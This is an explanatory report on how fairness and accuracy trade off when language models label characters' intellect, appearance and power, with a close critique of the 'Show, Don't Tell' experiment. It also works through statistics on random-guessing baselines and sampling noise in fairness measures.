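# The fairness-accuracy tradeoff when language models label social attributes: direct prompts, word lists and structured outputs

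## Labelling social attributes with a language model, and how fairness and accuracy are measured

Social-attribute labelling is the task of reading a text and assigning a socially meaningful property, such as power, intellect, gender or ethnicity, to a person or character in it. Human annotators have long done this by hand, but many researchers and companies now use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that responds to written instructions, or prompts. *Show, Don't Tell* (2024), by Jaipersaud and colleagues, includes an example in which a character named Sarah breaches a firewall. The task is to label her portrayal as low, neutral or high on intellect, appearance and power. The expected labels are high for intellect and neutral for the other two, because breaching a firewall is evidence of intelligence but not of good looks or authority over other people. The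 paper's experiment reported a tradeoff between how often a model's labels are right and how evenly its errors fall across demographic groups.

A reader can conclude that Sarah is clever even if the story never uses the word. *Portrayal* (Hoque, Kraus and colleagues, 2023) explains that literary theorists distinguish direct definition of a trait ("John is stressed") from indirect definition ("John tapped his foot and looked at his watch"). Most fiction relies on indirect definition, so a labeller has to infer traits and can fall back on stereotypes.

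### Who uses such labels

Writers and literary scholars are one group of users. Hoque and colleagues built an interactive tool that charts each character's actions, speech, emotions and appearance through a draft, and 12 writers and scholars tried it for a week. The writers found it useful for, among other things, spotting that they had unintentionally given priority to characters of one social identity. The tool displays clues and leaves the judgement to the user. Rosenbusch (2026), in *LLM_annotate*, goes further with a software package in which a language model lists what each character does and attaches traits to those actions. To argue for using a model, he gives the example of a sentence in which Dave serves himself before passing the bowl to his grandmother, and his father shakes his head. A reader infers that the father is strict about table manners, but no fixed dictionary of trait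 words would pick that up. In a trial on the script of *The Simpsons Movie*, a human check of 100 annotations found 95% correct but did not break the errors down by kind of character.

Scholars who study bias in stories need labels at a much larger scale. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) used published dictionaries to count words in 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 language models had written for a daughter or a son. Words of agency (roughly, acting and achieving) were 8.5% more frequent in the stories for sons, and words of communion (warmth and care) were 6.7% less frequent. Three human reviewers also rated 50 pairs of the stories, and the counts matched their ratings more closely for some qualities than for others. The team then had a language model score the same pairs by the same criteria, to compare its scores with the reviewers'. Earlier work on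 stories by the model GPT-3, which *Neutrality Bites* (2026) summarises, found that feminine characters were described mainly by their looks and masculine ones were associated with power. If the labeller in such a study tends to label male characters as powerful whatever the text contains, part of the bias that the study reports in the stories will come from the labeller.

The stakes are higher in content moderation, where a label can decide whether a post stays up. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models as detectors of hate speech, where the label depends on whether a statement attacks people as members of a protected group. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, adds hiring to these uses and shows why fairness is a concern in all of them. He had 19 models label short biographies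 that were identical except for the name. When an Asian name replaced a White one, 17 of the 19 models were more likely to call the person intelligent and 18 were less likely to call the person confident.

Other research infers gender or race from names alone to study who gets cited, hired or elected. The older tools for this are less accurate for some groups than for others. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) cites a survey of 19,924 scholars in which the best gender tool misgendered 43% of the Chinese women. Language models have looked like a remedy. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) reached up to 84.7% accuracy on voters in Florida and North Carolina who had reported their own race, compared with 68.2% for the standard method, which combines surname and place of residence.

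### From text to label

In this report, a labeller is the whole system that turns a text into a label: the model or models, the prompts and the answer format. Two people using the same model can therefore have different labellers, with different error rates.

In the simplest design, direct labelling, one model reads the story about Sarah and returns "high" for intellect. Its input is the whole text, including every word that reveals Sarah's demographic group.

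Chain-of-thought prompting is direct labelling in which the model is prompted to write out its reasoning before giving the label. Newer "reasoning" models have this step built in, and it is usually called "thinking". The model still reads the full text, so its reasoning can draw on the evidence or on the social group.

A word-list labeller divides the work between two models. One reads the story and writes a short list of descriptive words about Sarah, perhaps "skilled, focused, daring". A second model sees only that list and maps it to low, neutral or high. The hope is that her group drops out on the way, though so may some of the evidence. (Such a list is made afresh for each character, unlike the fixed dictionaries that *Once Upon a Bias* relied on.)

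Any of these designs can use structured output, which requires the model to reply in a fixed machine-readable format. The format is often JSON, a plain-text notation of named fields and values, and the model often has to choose from a closed set of labels. A program can then read thousands of answers without a person interpreting them. But if the set has no "unclear" option, the model must pick a label even when the text supports none of them.

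### Accuracy, group by group

Accuracy is the share of labels that match a reference answer. For race, the reference can be what people report about themselves. For intellect or power, it is a reader's judgement of the text or the intention of whoever wrote the test story, so "accurate" means agreement with that judgement or intention.

The analyst computes accuracy separately for each demographic group to see how evenly errors are distributed. The accuracy for group g, written a_g, is the number of correct labels on texts about that group divided by the number of those texts. A labeller may also leave some inputs without a usable label, by refusing or by answering "unknown", so accuracy depends on whether the divisor includes those inputs. Pipal and colleagues distinguish coverage, the share of inputs that get a usable label; conditional accuracy, the share of those labels that are correct;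 and total accuracy, the product of the two. A labeller that answers half its inputs and gets 90% of those right has a total accuracy of 45%. If its refusals are concentrated in one group, conditional accuracy can be equal across groups while total accuracy differs widely.

The main unfairness measure in *Show, Don't Tell* condenses the a_g into one number, the per-group variance. Groups belong to categories: women and men to gender, for instance, and Muslims and Christians to religion. The experiment had 19 identities in five categories. With K categories, and G_k for the set of groups in category k, the measure is

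$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{Var}_{g \in G_k}(a_g)$$

where the variance is the average squared distance of the groups' accuracies from the mean of their category. Suppose a labeller is right on 60% of texts about women and 70% of texts about men. The mean is 65, each group lies 5 points from it, and the variance is 25. Suppose it also scores 62%, 65% and 68% on three religions, for a variance of (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. Then U = (25 + 6)/2 = 15.5, in squared percentage points. Zero means equal accuracy within every category.

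U does not show whether the labeller does worse on women or on men, because squaring removes the direction of the gap. Because U averages over categories, small gaps in four categories can mask a large gap in the fifth. U also doesn't measure overall accuracy. Random guessing among three labels is right about a third of the time for every group, so the expected accuracy gap is zero. Similarly, Wei and Niethammer (2021) note in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* that almost all fairness measures rate a completely random classifier as perfectly fair.

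### Three other measures of unfairness

The largest accuracy gap is the highest a_g in a category minus the lowest. It is easier to explain than the variance, and with two groups it carries the same information. With more groups, the two measures can rank labellers differently. A labeller that is 70% accurate on five groups and 60% on a sixth has a gap of 10 points and a variance of 13.9. One that is 61% accurate on three groups and 69% on the other three has a smaller gap, 8 points, but a larger variance, 16. The gap is the more useful measure when the concern is a single badly served group.

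The demographic parity difference is the difference between two groups in how often they receive a given label, such as the share of women labelled "high" on intellect compared with the share of men. It does not take into account whether the labels are correct. When the texts are matched, as in Törnberg's biographies, any systematic difference comes from the name. Unmatched texts may really portray the groups differently, and Wei and Niethammer warn that forcing parity in such a case can itself discriminate. In a study of bias in stories, the difference may be the finding, because a perfect labeller will show a large parity difference if the novels in a collection do give men more power.

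The counterfactual flip rate is the share of texts whose label changes when the analyst changes only the stated demographic group. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of two sentences that a fair detector should treat alike, one calling all Moroccans troublemakers and the other calling all Dutch people troublemakers. For more than two groups, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, compare every pair of versions of each text and calculate the share of pairs that disagree. They tested 18 models on 3,000 call transcripts, changing names, accents and background details such as past performance scores. The flip rate ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%, and more accurate models did not reliably have lower flip rates.

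Flip rates are calculated without reference answers, so a labeller that replies "neutral" to everything gets a perfect score of zero. They are also unsuitable for inferring race from a name, because the name is both the evidence for the label and the signal of the group, so a good labeller should change its answer when the name changes.

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. It uses 100 stories, 50 of which portray the main character as high in intellect. Each story has two versions, identical except that the character is a woman in one and a man in the other, so both have the same correct label. The only labels are "high" and "not high", to keep the arithmetic simple.

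| Labeller | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | U | Largest gap | Labelled "high", women / men | Parity difference | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 points | 30% / 70% | 40 points | 40% |
| Q | 70% | 90% | 100 | 20 points | 50% / 50% | 0 points | 20% |
| R | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 points | 0% / 0% | 0 points | 0% |

Labeller P denies "high" to 20 women who deserve it and gives it to 20 men who do not. This is a clear stereotype, but both accuracy measures are zero because the number of errors is the same for women and men. Labeller Q makes ten mistakes about men, and the same ten plus 20 more about women. In each group, it misses as many deserving characters as it wrongly labels "high", so the totals for women and men stay equal and the parity difference does not reveal the problem. Labeller R answers "not high" every time, which gives it a perfect score on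 all four measures even though its labels are useless.

Flip rate and demographic parity also diverge in real results. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, ran three reasoning models on three decision tasks, such as predicting credit default, with thinking switched on and off. Thinking raised the flip rate in all nine combinations of model and task. The demographic parity difference rose in four, fell in four and barely changed in one, so an auditor who looked only at parity could have reported that thinking made the models either more or less fair. Pan and colleagues write that the two kinds of fairness "capture different harms and can conflict".

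High accuracy is no safeguard either. The four detectors in Wang and Song's test all exceeded 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements. The test included 325 hateful sentence templates, each filled in turn with the names of seven groups. For the model Hy4 Preview, changing the group changed the verdict somewhere among the seven versions in 10.5% of these templates, and its misses fell disproportionately on statements about women. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash the figure was 0.9%, although its balanced accuracy was marginally the lowest of the four. (These percentages count templates with any disagreement among seven versions, so they are not comparable with the pairwise rates from the call transcripts.)

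Choosing a fairness measure therefore means choosing which harm to look for, and no labeller can be expected to satisfy every measure. In their survey *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research*, Parraga, More and colleagues (2022) say that meeting every definition of fairness at once is infeasible in real applications.

### The Pareto frontier

Once an analyst has settled on one measure of accuracy and one of unfairness, each labeller becomes a point on a chart. Take three invented ones:

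| Labeller | Accuracy | U |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2.7 |
| B | 46% | 0.6 |
| C | 40% | 1.5 |

B is more accurate and less unfair than C, so on these figures there is no reason to pick C, however a user weighs the two goals. In technical terms, B dominates C. A is right 14 points more often than B, but B spreads its errors more evenly. Ranking A and B therefore requires deciding how much accuracy a reduction of 2.1 in U is worth. A moderator whose mistakes silence people may decide differently from a novelist checking a draft.

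The Pareto frontier is the set of labellers that no other available labeller dominates, here A and B. If someone devised a labeller D with 61% accuracy and a U of 0.5, it would dominate all three, and the apparent conflict between A and B would prove to have been a result of which labellers were available. The frontier also depends on the measure, so C might rejoin it if the flip rate replaced U. People can use the frontier to discard dominated labellers before they argue about values, and Wei and Niethammer suggest that a regulator could consult it when deciding which tradeoff is acceptable.

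Researchers studied tradeoffs between fairness and accuracy in trained classifiers well before they began prompting language models for labels. They commonly added a penalty for unfairness to the training objective and varied its weight. Someone who prompts a ready-made model cannot adjust such a weight, and instead gets different levels of fairness and accuracy by changing the prompt, the answer format or the number of models in the chain.

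## The character-portrayal experiment that found the tradeoff

*Show, Don't Tell* compared labellers that differ in just these ways. Brandon Jaipersaud, Zining Zhu, Frank Rudzicz and Elliot Creager presented it at a workshop of the 2024 NeurIPS conference, a large machine-learning meeting. They set out to find a better method for inferring how a story portrays a character when the text doesn't say so outright, and most of the paper is about accuracy rather than fairness. They found the tradeoff when they added demographic details to their test stories and ran the same methods again.

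### The older method

The baseline method came from *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (Huang, Brahman and colleagues, 2021), which looked for gender bias in stories by GPT-2, an early language model. To infer what characters were like from what they did, the study used COMET, a commonsense model that predates the habit of prompting large models for such inferences. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (*COMET*, 2019) built it by further training the first GPT model on collections of short statements about everyday life. The relevant collection supplied 710,000 training examples, each linking an event to a likely cause, effect or personal attribute. From a sentence in which Alice gives Bob a cup of coffee, COMET might infer that she is generous, kind and thoughtful. When COMET gave only its most probable answer, human judges accepted 77% of the attributes,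 almost the same as the 78% they accepted among attributes written by people.

Huang, Brahman and colleagues replaced the characters' names with placeholders, ran COMET on one sentence at a time and collected the words it produced about the protagonist. They then compared those words with fixed vocabularies for intellect and appearance. The association between a word x and a vocabulary L was

$$S(x,L) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{a \in L} \cos\big(e(x), e(a)\big)$$

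where e(x) is a list of numbers that represents the word, and the cosine is close to 1 for two words that people use in similar contexts. For power, they measured whether a word was closer to a vocabulary of strength or to one of weakness. Male protagonists scored higher on intellect and female protagonists on appearance. Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, later used COMET on stories by GPT-3.5 and by Reddit users, and found similar biases in both.

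Scores like these can show that one set of stories differs from another, but they are coarse. In the 2024 study, a word counted towards appearance whether it was flattering or not. The scores also can't be checked for accuracy on a particular character, because that requires stories with known answers, and these stories have none.

### Two thousand stories with an answer key

Jaipersaud and colleagues built ImPortPrompts (short for "Implicit Portrayal Prompts"), a dataset of 2,000 stories, by specifying each story before a model from the GPT or Claude family wrote it. They set the number of characters (one to five), the length (5, 10, 15 or 20 sentences), a genre and title from a list of 50, and each character's role as protagonist, antagonist or victim. They also assigned every character a level of intellect, appearance and power. The correct labels are these assigned levels rather than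 readers' judgments of the finished stories.

The label "neutral" means that the text gives too little information to decide, not that the character falls in the middle. If a character changes, the end of the story counts most, so someone who starts out powerful and loses that power is labeled "low".

The writing model had to convey each character through actions, decisions and interactions. The instructions banned ten words for each attribute, such as "clever", "ugly" and "powerful", and any sign of a character's demographic group, so characters have names like Protagonist1 and Victim2 and the only pronoun for them is "they". Sarah, who breached the firewall, comes from an illustration in the paper and would have broken these rules. To get coherent stories, the team used tree-of-thoughts prompting, having the model draft several plans and pick one, then write several stories from that plan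 and pick one.

Scripts checked each story's length, number of characters and use of banned words. People also read a random 100 of the stories and found few breaches, although some phrases were borderline, such as "charismatic wedding planner" as a sign of high power. Their form had a field for each character's portrayal as low, neutral or high, so their agreement with the key could be calculated, but the paper doesn't report it. The other 1,900 stories had only the automatic checks. When a labeller disagrees with the key, the labeller may have misread the story, or the story may not portray what the instructions asked for.

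ImPortPrompts has some advantages over older collections, which protagonists dominate. Antagonists and victims make up a much larger share of it, and its vocabulary is more varied, scoring 67 on a standard index compared with 45 to 48 for three other collections. But its stories on different topics are more alike than those in any of the three, with an average similarity of 0.49 compared with 0.14 to 0.45. The paper's abstract lists this "greater cross-topic similarity" as an advantage, while its results table treats it as a lack of diversity.

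### The labellers and their prompts

The team calls its family of labellers LIIPA, short for "LLMs for Inferring Implicit Portrayal for Character Analysis". Another of the paper's examples helps show how the labellers differ. In it, a character named Eleanor studies the patterns on a door with a knowing gaze, walks in confidently and silences the room when she speaks.

LIIPA-direct is direct labelling. Google's model Gemini reads the whole passage and labels Eleanor's intellect, appearance and power. The team tried four prompts for this:

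- The plain prompt defines the three attributes and asks for the labels.
- The chain-of-thought prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning about each attribute, followed by the labels in JSON.
- The tree-of-thoughts version first asks for a short plan for analysing this particular story, and a further prompt tells the model to carry the plan out. Despite the name, these prompts have no step for choosing among several plans, unlike the ones that produced the stories.
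- The least-to-most version asks the model to split the task into three smaller problems, the last of which is the labelling itself. The model then solves them in order and sees its earlier answers each time.

LIIPA-story labels characters using word lists. One model reads the whole story and writes five attributes for each character. Eleanor's might be "perceptive, confident, calm, commanding, reserved". A second model, which the paper calls a judge, receives the list and the definitions of intellect, appearance and power. The first model does not receive those definitions. Its prompt asks for "personality, traits, or qualities" and does not mention looks or authority, so evidence about either may never reach the judge.

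LIIPA-sentence also produces word lists, but the first model receives one sentence at a time and writes five attributes for the named character from that sentence alone. For example, it would have to describe Eleanor from a sentence that says only that the room went quiet when "she" spoke. The second model still does the labelling.

The baseline, COMET-ICP (for "Implicit Character Portrayal"), replaces the model that writes the list with COMET and also works sentence by sentence. Jaipersaud and colleagues gave COMET's words to the same second model that labelled the other lists, whereas the 2021 study had scored them against fixed vocabularies. This makes the comparison cleaner, because LIIPA-sentence and COMET-ICP differ mainly in which model supplies the words. But the paper's description of COMET-ICP as a "non-LLM" baseline is only partly accurate, because a large language model assigns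 the final label.

The 2021 study gives a reason to doubt that a word list removes information about a character's group, since words can carry traces of gender even when none of them mentions it. Researchers replaced all the names with placeholders and trained a classifier to guess the protagonist's gender from COMET's inferences alone. The classifier was right 68% of the time.

### Accuracy on the original stories

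Before any identities were added, the ranking from most to least accurate was LIIPA-direct, LIIPA-story, LIIPA-sentence, COMET-ICP. LIIPA-direct came first for every attribute and every label. It avoids the word list, where evidence can be lost. The rest of the order is what one would expect, since a modern language model can infer more from a sentence than COMET can, and more from a whole story than from separate sentences.

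Accuracy also varied with the correct label. The methods were generally better at recognising "high" portrayals than "low" ones. On appearance, all of them did much better when the correct label was "neutral" than when it was "low" or "high". The authors suggest that models avoid taking a position on looks, or that looks are more subjective and culturally dependent than the other two attributes.

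Another possible explanation is that the dataset's answer key is wrong for some stories. The writing model had to make a character good-looking or plain without using words like "attractive" or "plain", or any physical detail that might reveal a demographic group. Some of those stories may well contain no evidence about looks, in which case "neutral" is the sensible answer. An agreement rate for each attribute from the 100 hand-checked stories would largely settle this.

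The team also examined how accuracy changed with the number of characters and the length of the story. Extra characters reduced accuracy more for the two methods that read one sentence at a time. This makes sense, because a sentence that refers to each of two or three people as "they" may not show who did what. Single-character stories don't have this problem, and they were the only ones in which the whole-story methods did not both beat the sentence-based ones.

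Length had the opposite effect. LIIPA-direct and LIIPA-story became less accurate as stories grew longer, while the sentence-based methods lost less accuracy. The paper suggests "information overload" as the reason. That would be surprising for stories of about 20 sentences, since the Gemini 1.5 report it cites describes a model that can take in millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The experiment does not test this or any other explanation. LIIPA-direct was still clearly the most accurate at every length and with every number of characters, so neither result is a reason to prefer word lists for short fiction. We also can't infer much from either result about novels, which are hundreds of times longer than anything in the dataset.

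### Adding an identity

For the fairness test, the team had a language model insert a demographic identity into the anonymous stories, and then measured accuracy again against the same key. The logic is that a character who cracks a code is just as clever after the text calls her a woman. The 19 identities fall into five categories:

| Category | Identities |
|---|---|
| Disability | physically disabled, able-bodied |
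| Religion | Jewish, Christian, atheist, religious |
| Race | African, Hispanic, Asian, Caucasian |
| Gender | man, woman, transgender man, transgender woman, non-binary |
| Politics | lifelong Democrat, lifelong Republican, Barack Obama supporter, Donald Trump supporter |

The list comes from *Bias Runs Deep*, in which Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) told models to answer test questions while playing one of these people. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one, and it sometimes declined to answer a mathematics question, citing the disability. *Show, Don't Tell* instead gives the identity to a character in the text. Some identities on the list overlap for this purpose. A Christian is also a religious person, and many Obama supporters are lifelong Democrats, so comparisons of accuracy within a category are not always between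 distinct groups.

With LIIPA-direct, accuracy on power fell by about 6% for characters who became women but not for those who became men. It rose slightly for religious and Caucasian characters and fell for the other identities in the religion and race categories. Nearly every identity lowered accuracy, and the team found similar disparities for intellect and appearance.

Part of the drop could come from editing the stories rather than from the identities added. The paper does not name the model that inserted the identities or print its prompt, so readers can't tell whether the stories gained a short phrase or were rewritten more broadly. It also reports no control in which the model inserted something irrelevant, such as a character's home town. But accuracy held up for men, whose stories presumably went through the same process, which suggests that editing isn't the whole explanation.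 With about 300 samples per demographic category, it is also unclear how much of a 6% gap is due to chance.

The largest shift in errors across all three attributes was from "low" to "neutral". It accounted for 344 cases, or 3.14%, which implies a total of roughly 11,000 labels. When the text stated an identity, the model was more likely to label a weak or foolish character "neutral", meaning not clearly portrayed either way. One possible cause is that developers train their models to avoid unflattering statements about members of social groups, but the experiment did not test this. Someone using the model to audit fiction for demeaning portrayals would therefore miss some of these characters.

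### The tradeoff

The team calculated the per-group variance for each labeller and plotted it against accuracy. The paper contains the chart but no table of its values, so the results are best given as ranks:

| Labeller | Accuracy | Evenness across groups |
|---|---|---|
| LIIPA-direct | 1st | 4th |
| LIIPA-story | 2nd | 2nd |
| LIIPA-sentence | 3rd | 1st |
| COMET-ICP | 4th | 3rd |

Among the three LIIPA methods, higher accuracy comes with less evenness, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. COMET-ICP is not, because LIIPA-story and LIIPA-sentence each beat it on both measures. The four direct prompts appear as one labeller in the table and as separate points on the chart, but the text includes no comparison of them.

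The chart's accuracy axis has marks from 33%, the level of random guessing among three labels, to 60%, so even the best labeller was far from reliable when judged against the answer key. The unfairness axis has marks from 0 to 4. If those are squared percentage points, a variance of 4 means that a group's accuracy typically lies about 2 points from its category's average. In that case, the differences in evenness are small on average compared with the differences in accuracy. The gap between two particular groups, such as women and men, can still be much larger than the average suggests.

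The paper concludes that more context and more "intermediate computation" tend to raise accuracy, potentially making the labels less fair. The part about context fits the ranking. The part about intermediate computation is harder to accept, because word lists are a form of intermediate computation, as stated in the paper's introduction, and they are at the fair end of the chart. It is simpler to say that the direct methods let the labelling model see the story, including the stated identity, and the word-list methods do not. It is also possible that the word lists look fairer only because their labels are closer to guesses. The chart's fitted curve makes the tradeoff look smooth, but according to the legend it excludes outliers, which the text doesn't identify.

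### Contradictions in the paper

The paper is inconsistent about which model did which task. In the main text, Gemini writes the word lists and GPT-4 turns them into labels. In the appendix, a GPT model writes the lists and Gemini does the labelling. In both accounts, Gemini produces the direct labels.

If the main text is correct, the direct labels came from Gemini and the word-list labels from GPT-4, so some of the apparent tradeoff could come from differences between the two models. If the appendix is correct, Gemini produced every label, so the tradeoff can't be due to a difference between models.

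The mix of models was meant to prevent self-preference, the tendency of a language model to favour text it wrote. According to the appendix, the labels must come from a different model family than the stories and the lists. The arrangement in the main text breaks that rule, since GPT models wrote some of the stories and GPT-4 labelled the lists. The defence given there is that GPT-4 saw only Gemini's words and never the stories. This is a reasonable response to the concern about self-preference, but it does not help with the comparison between Gemini and GPT-4.

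The answer format also varied. The prompts for LIIPA-story and chain-of-thought required JSON, while the prompt for LIIPA-sentence required a list in square brackets. The introduction includes structured output among the choices that produce the tradeoff, but no test in the paper changes only the format.

The paper is also inconsistent about the baseline. The abstract states that all LIIPA variants beat the non-LLM baselines in both fairness and accuracy. The results section makes that claim only for the two word-list variants, and it groups COMET-ICP with the methods that are fairer than LIIPA-direct. The ranks in the table above follow the results section. If the results section is right, a researcher who replaced COMET-ICP with LIIPA-direct would get more accurate labels but a more uneven spread of errors, which a reader of the abstract alone would not expect. The shorter workshop version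 of *Show, Don't Tell* has the same mismatch.

Finally, the conclusion describes LIIPA as "robust to longer texts with more characters". The results show robustness only to the number of characters, and only for the methods that read the whole story. These were also the methods that got worse as the texts got longer.

### Later versions and later use

The preprint record for *Show, Don't Tell* lists only one version, submitted on 5 December 2024, so the authors do not appear to have corrected any of this. The conference's listing has a different abstract, which does not mention the tradeoff.

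No replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. The clearest case of later work building on the paper is Rosenbusch's annotation package, which uses the accuracy result but not the fairness result. He cites *Show, Don't Tell* and another study as reasons for making OpenAI's GPT-4o the default model. But in both accounts of the experiment, the model that labelled the stories directly was Gemini, so the paper provides little support for that choice.

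All the models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them several times. Newer models may well read the stories more accurately, but only a new run of the same test would show whether they also treat an inserted "woman" and an inserted "man" alike.

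## How much of the tradeoff guessing and sampling noise can explain

A labeller can look fairer simply by being wrong more often, since random guessing among three labels scores about 33% for every group and so counts as perfectly fair. Some or all of the apparent fairness of the word-list methods in *Show, Don't Tell* could have come from this effect, and its size is easy to calculate. (The arithmetic in this section is this report's own, except where the text names a source.)

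### What random answers do to the variance

Suppose an analyst takes a direct labeller's answers and replaces a share q of them, picked at random, with random guesses. Group g keeps its old accuracy a_g on the remaining answers and gets one third of the guesses right:

$$a'_g = (1-q)\,a_g + \frac{q}{3}$$

Subtracting one third from both sides, and writing s for 1 − q, gives

$$a'_g - \tfrac{1}{3} = s\left(a_g - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)$$

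Every group's distance from 33.3% is multiplied by s, and so are the distances between groups. Variance is an average of squared distances, so it is multiplied by s squared, as is U, the per-group variance averaged over categories. If guessing halves a labeller's margin over chance, it cuts the measured unfairness to a quarter.

If a direct labeller has accuracies of 62%, 60% and 58% on three groups, lowering its mean accuracy to 46% requires s = 0.475, which means replacing just over half of its answers with random guesses.

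| | Direct labeller | With 52.5% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 62% | 46.95% |
| Group 2 | 60% | 46.00% |
| Group 3 | 58% | 45.05% |
| Variance | 2.67 | 0.60 |

Unfairness falls by more than three quarters even though nobody has removed any bias and every group is worse off, including the one that was already worst served.

These are also the figures for labellers A and B in the earlier example of a Pareto frontier. B could be A with half its answers replaced by guesses, even though it looked like a sensible choice for someone who cares a lot about evenness. Being on the frontier is therefore weak evidence that a method is good, since anyone can create new points there by adding guesses.

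### The random-replacement baseline

The diluted labellers form a curve that runs from the direct labeller down to pure guessing. If the direct labeller has accuracy A_D and unfairness U_D, the baseline's unfairness at any lower accuracy A is

$$U_{\text{base}}(A) = U_D\left(\frac{A - 33.3}{A_D - 33.3}\right)^2$$

A word list should be credited with improving fairness only if its U is below this curve at the word list's accuracy. In the example, a word list with 46% accuracy would need a U below 0.60. With a U of 0.9, it would have only a third of the direct labeller's variance but would still be worse than adding noise to the direct labeller. When there are several direct prompts, as in the experiment, the analyst should use the one with the lowest curve.

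Without the coordinates of the points in *Show, Don't Tell*, readers can't tell whether its word lists pass. But the ranks are enough to rule out guessing alone as the explanation for the difference between COMET-ICP and LIIPA-sentence. COMET-ICP was both less accurate and less even, whereas replacing some of LIIPA-sentence's answers with guesses would have made it more even. Guessing would, however, produce the observed order of the three LIIPA methods.

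Software engineers have used a similar check on trained classifiers since *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested 12 methods for reducing bias. In 15% of cases, the method achieved a worse tradeoff than a baseline of deliberately degraded models. In another 34%, it reduced accuracy and increased bias. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied the check to 17 methods because a gain in fairness may merely result from lost performance. Such checks are still rare. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) found random baselines in only 13 of 308 experiments.

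*Fairea* replaces predictions with the most common label instead of the random guesses used in the baseline above. Chen and colleagues found that this fails for gaps in error rates. In one of their datasets, 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income, so a model that answers "low income" for everyone is right about 69% of the men and 89% of the women. The most degraded model therefore has a 20-point accuracy gap. Uniform guessing avoids this problem because its expected accuracy doesn't depend on the mix of correct labels.

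Real word lists probably don't fail by uniform guessing. A second model that finds no evidence about a character's looks may well answer "neutral" every time. If each group has the same stories, this also pulls all the accuracies towards a single value, the share of characters whose correct label is "neutral". If that share is 40%, diluting the example labeller to 46% accuracy requires s = 0.3, and the variance falls to 0.24, compared with 0.60 under uniform guessing. A careful test would try both kinds of replacement and require the word list's variance to be below the lower of the two results.

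### Sampling noise

Even a labeller with the same true accuracy for every group will show some differences in a finite test. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the variance an analyst observes between groups is, on average, too high:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \text{average sampling variance}$$

For a group with accuracy p on n independent cases, the sampling variance of the measured accuracy is p(1 − p)/n. At 60% accuracy, this is 60 × 40 / 300 = 8 squared percentage points with 300 cases, and 1.2 with 2,000.

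The formula uses a variance that divides by the number of groups minus one, which would give 4 rather than 2.67 for the three groups above. *Show, Don't Tell* doesn't state its divisor. If it divided by the number of groups, chance would add somewhat less to U, about 5.7 with 300 cases per group and 0.85 with 2,000, given the experiment's five categories of two to five identities. With 2,000 cases, repeated tests of a perfectly even labeller would typically give a U about 0.3 above or below 0.85.

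These amounts are large compared with the published chart's unfairness axis, which only goes up to about 4, and the points have no intervals around them. The paper gives a sample size of 2,000 for this chart and about 300 per category for the accuracy changes by identity, but it doesn't give the number of cases of each identity used to calculate each point on the chart. If unfairness is measured in squared percentage points, chance could account for anything from a modest part of the plotted unfairness to all of it.

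Sampling noise doesn't favour word lists. Chance adds about the same amount to every labeller's U, because p(1 − p) is nearly the same at 46% accuracy as at 60%. But it does make small differences between labellers unreliable, so their ranking is unreliable too.

Sampling noise also complicates the random-replacement test, because it does not shrink when guesses replace real labels. If 0.8 of the 2.67 in the example is noise, as expected with 2,000 independent cases per group, the diluted labeller's measured variance would be about 1.25 rather than 0.60, and the formula's threshold for word lists would be too low. It is safer to replace real labels with random ones many times and measure U each time.

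The sampling noise may be smaller than these estimates, because the team inserted different identities into the same pool of stories, so the cases were not independent. A confusing story tends to produce errors whichever identity it contains, and errors that all groups share cancel out in a comparison between groups. Suppose that swapping one identity for another changes whether the label is right in 10% of cases, and that half of those changes correct the label and half make it wrong. The noise then falls from 8 to about 1.7 with 300 cases, and from 1.2 to 0.25 with 2,000.

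Stories also contain up to five characters, and the extra labels per story reduce noise. The reduction is smaller than the number of labels suggests, because one badly written story can cause errors about several characters. The paper doesn't report how often correctness changed with the identity or how strongly errors clustered within stories, so the total reduction is unknown.

### Statistics that would settle it

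A paired bootstrap would account for both the shared stories and the multiple characters. The analyst draws stories at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, keeping all of each story's identity versions, characters and labellers' answers together. The analyst then dilutes the direct labeller's answers with guesses until its accuracy matches the word list's, computes both values of U and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the differences shows whether the word list's advantage over added guesses is larger than chance would produce.

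An ordinary bootstrap of the variance is unreliable, however. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy 1,000 times, and none of the resulting 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero. The resampled data contain chance variation twice, once from the original sample and once from the resampling. Subtracting an estimate of both raised the share of intervals containing the true value to 99.7%. When the groups did differ, the same correction raised the share from 15% to 95%. The published correction assumes independent cases, so an analyst of paired stories would have to estimate the noise from the pairs. Signed differences between two named groups, such as women minus men, avoid the upward bias and are easier to understand.

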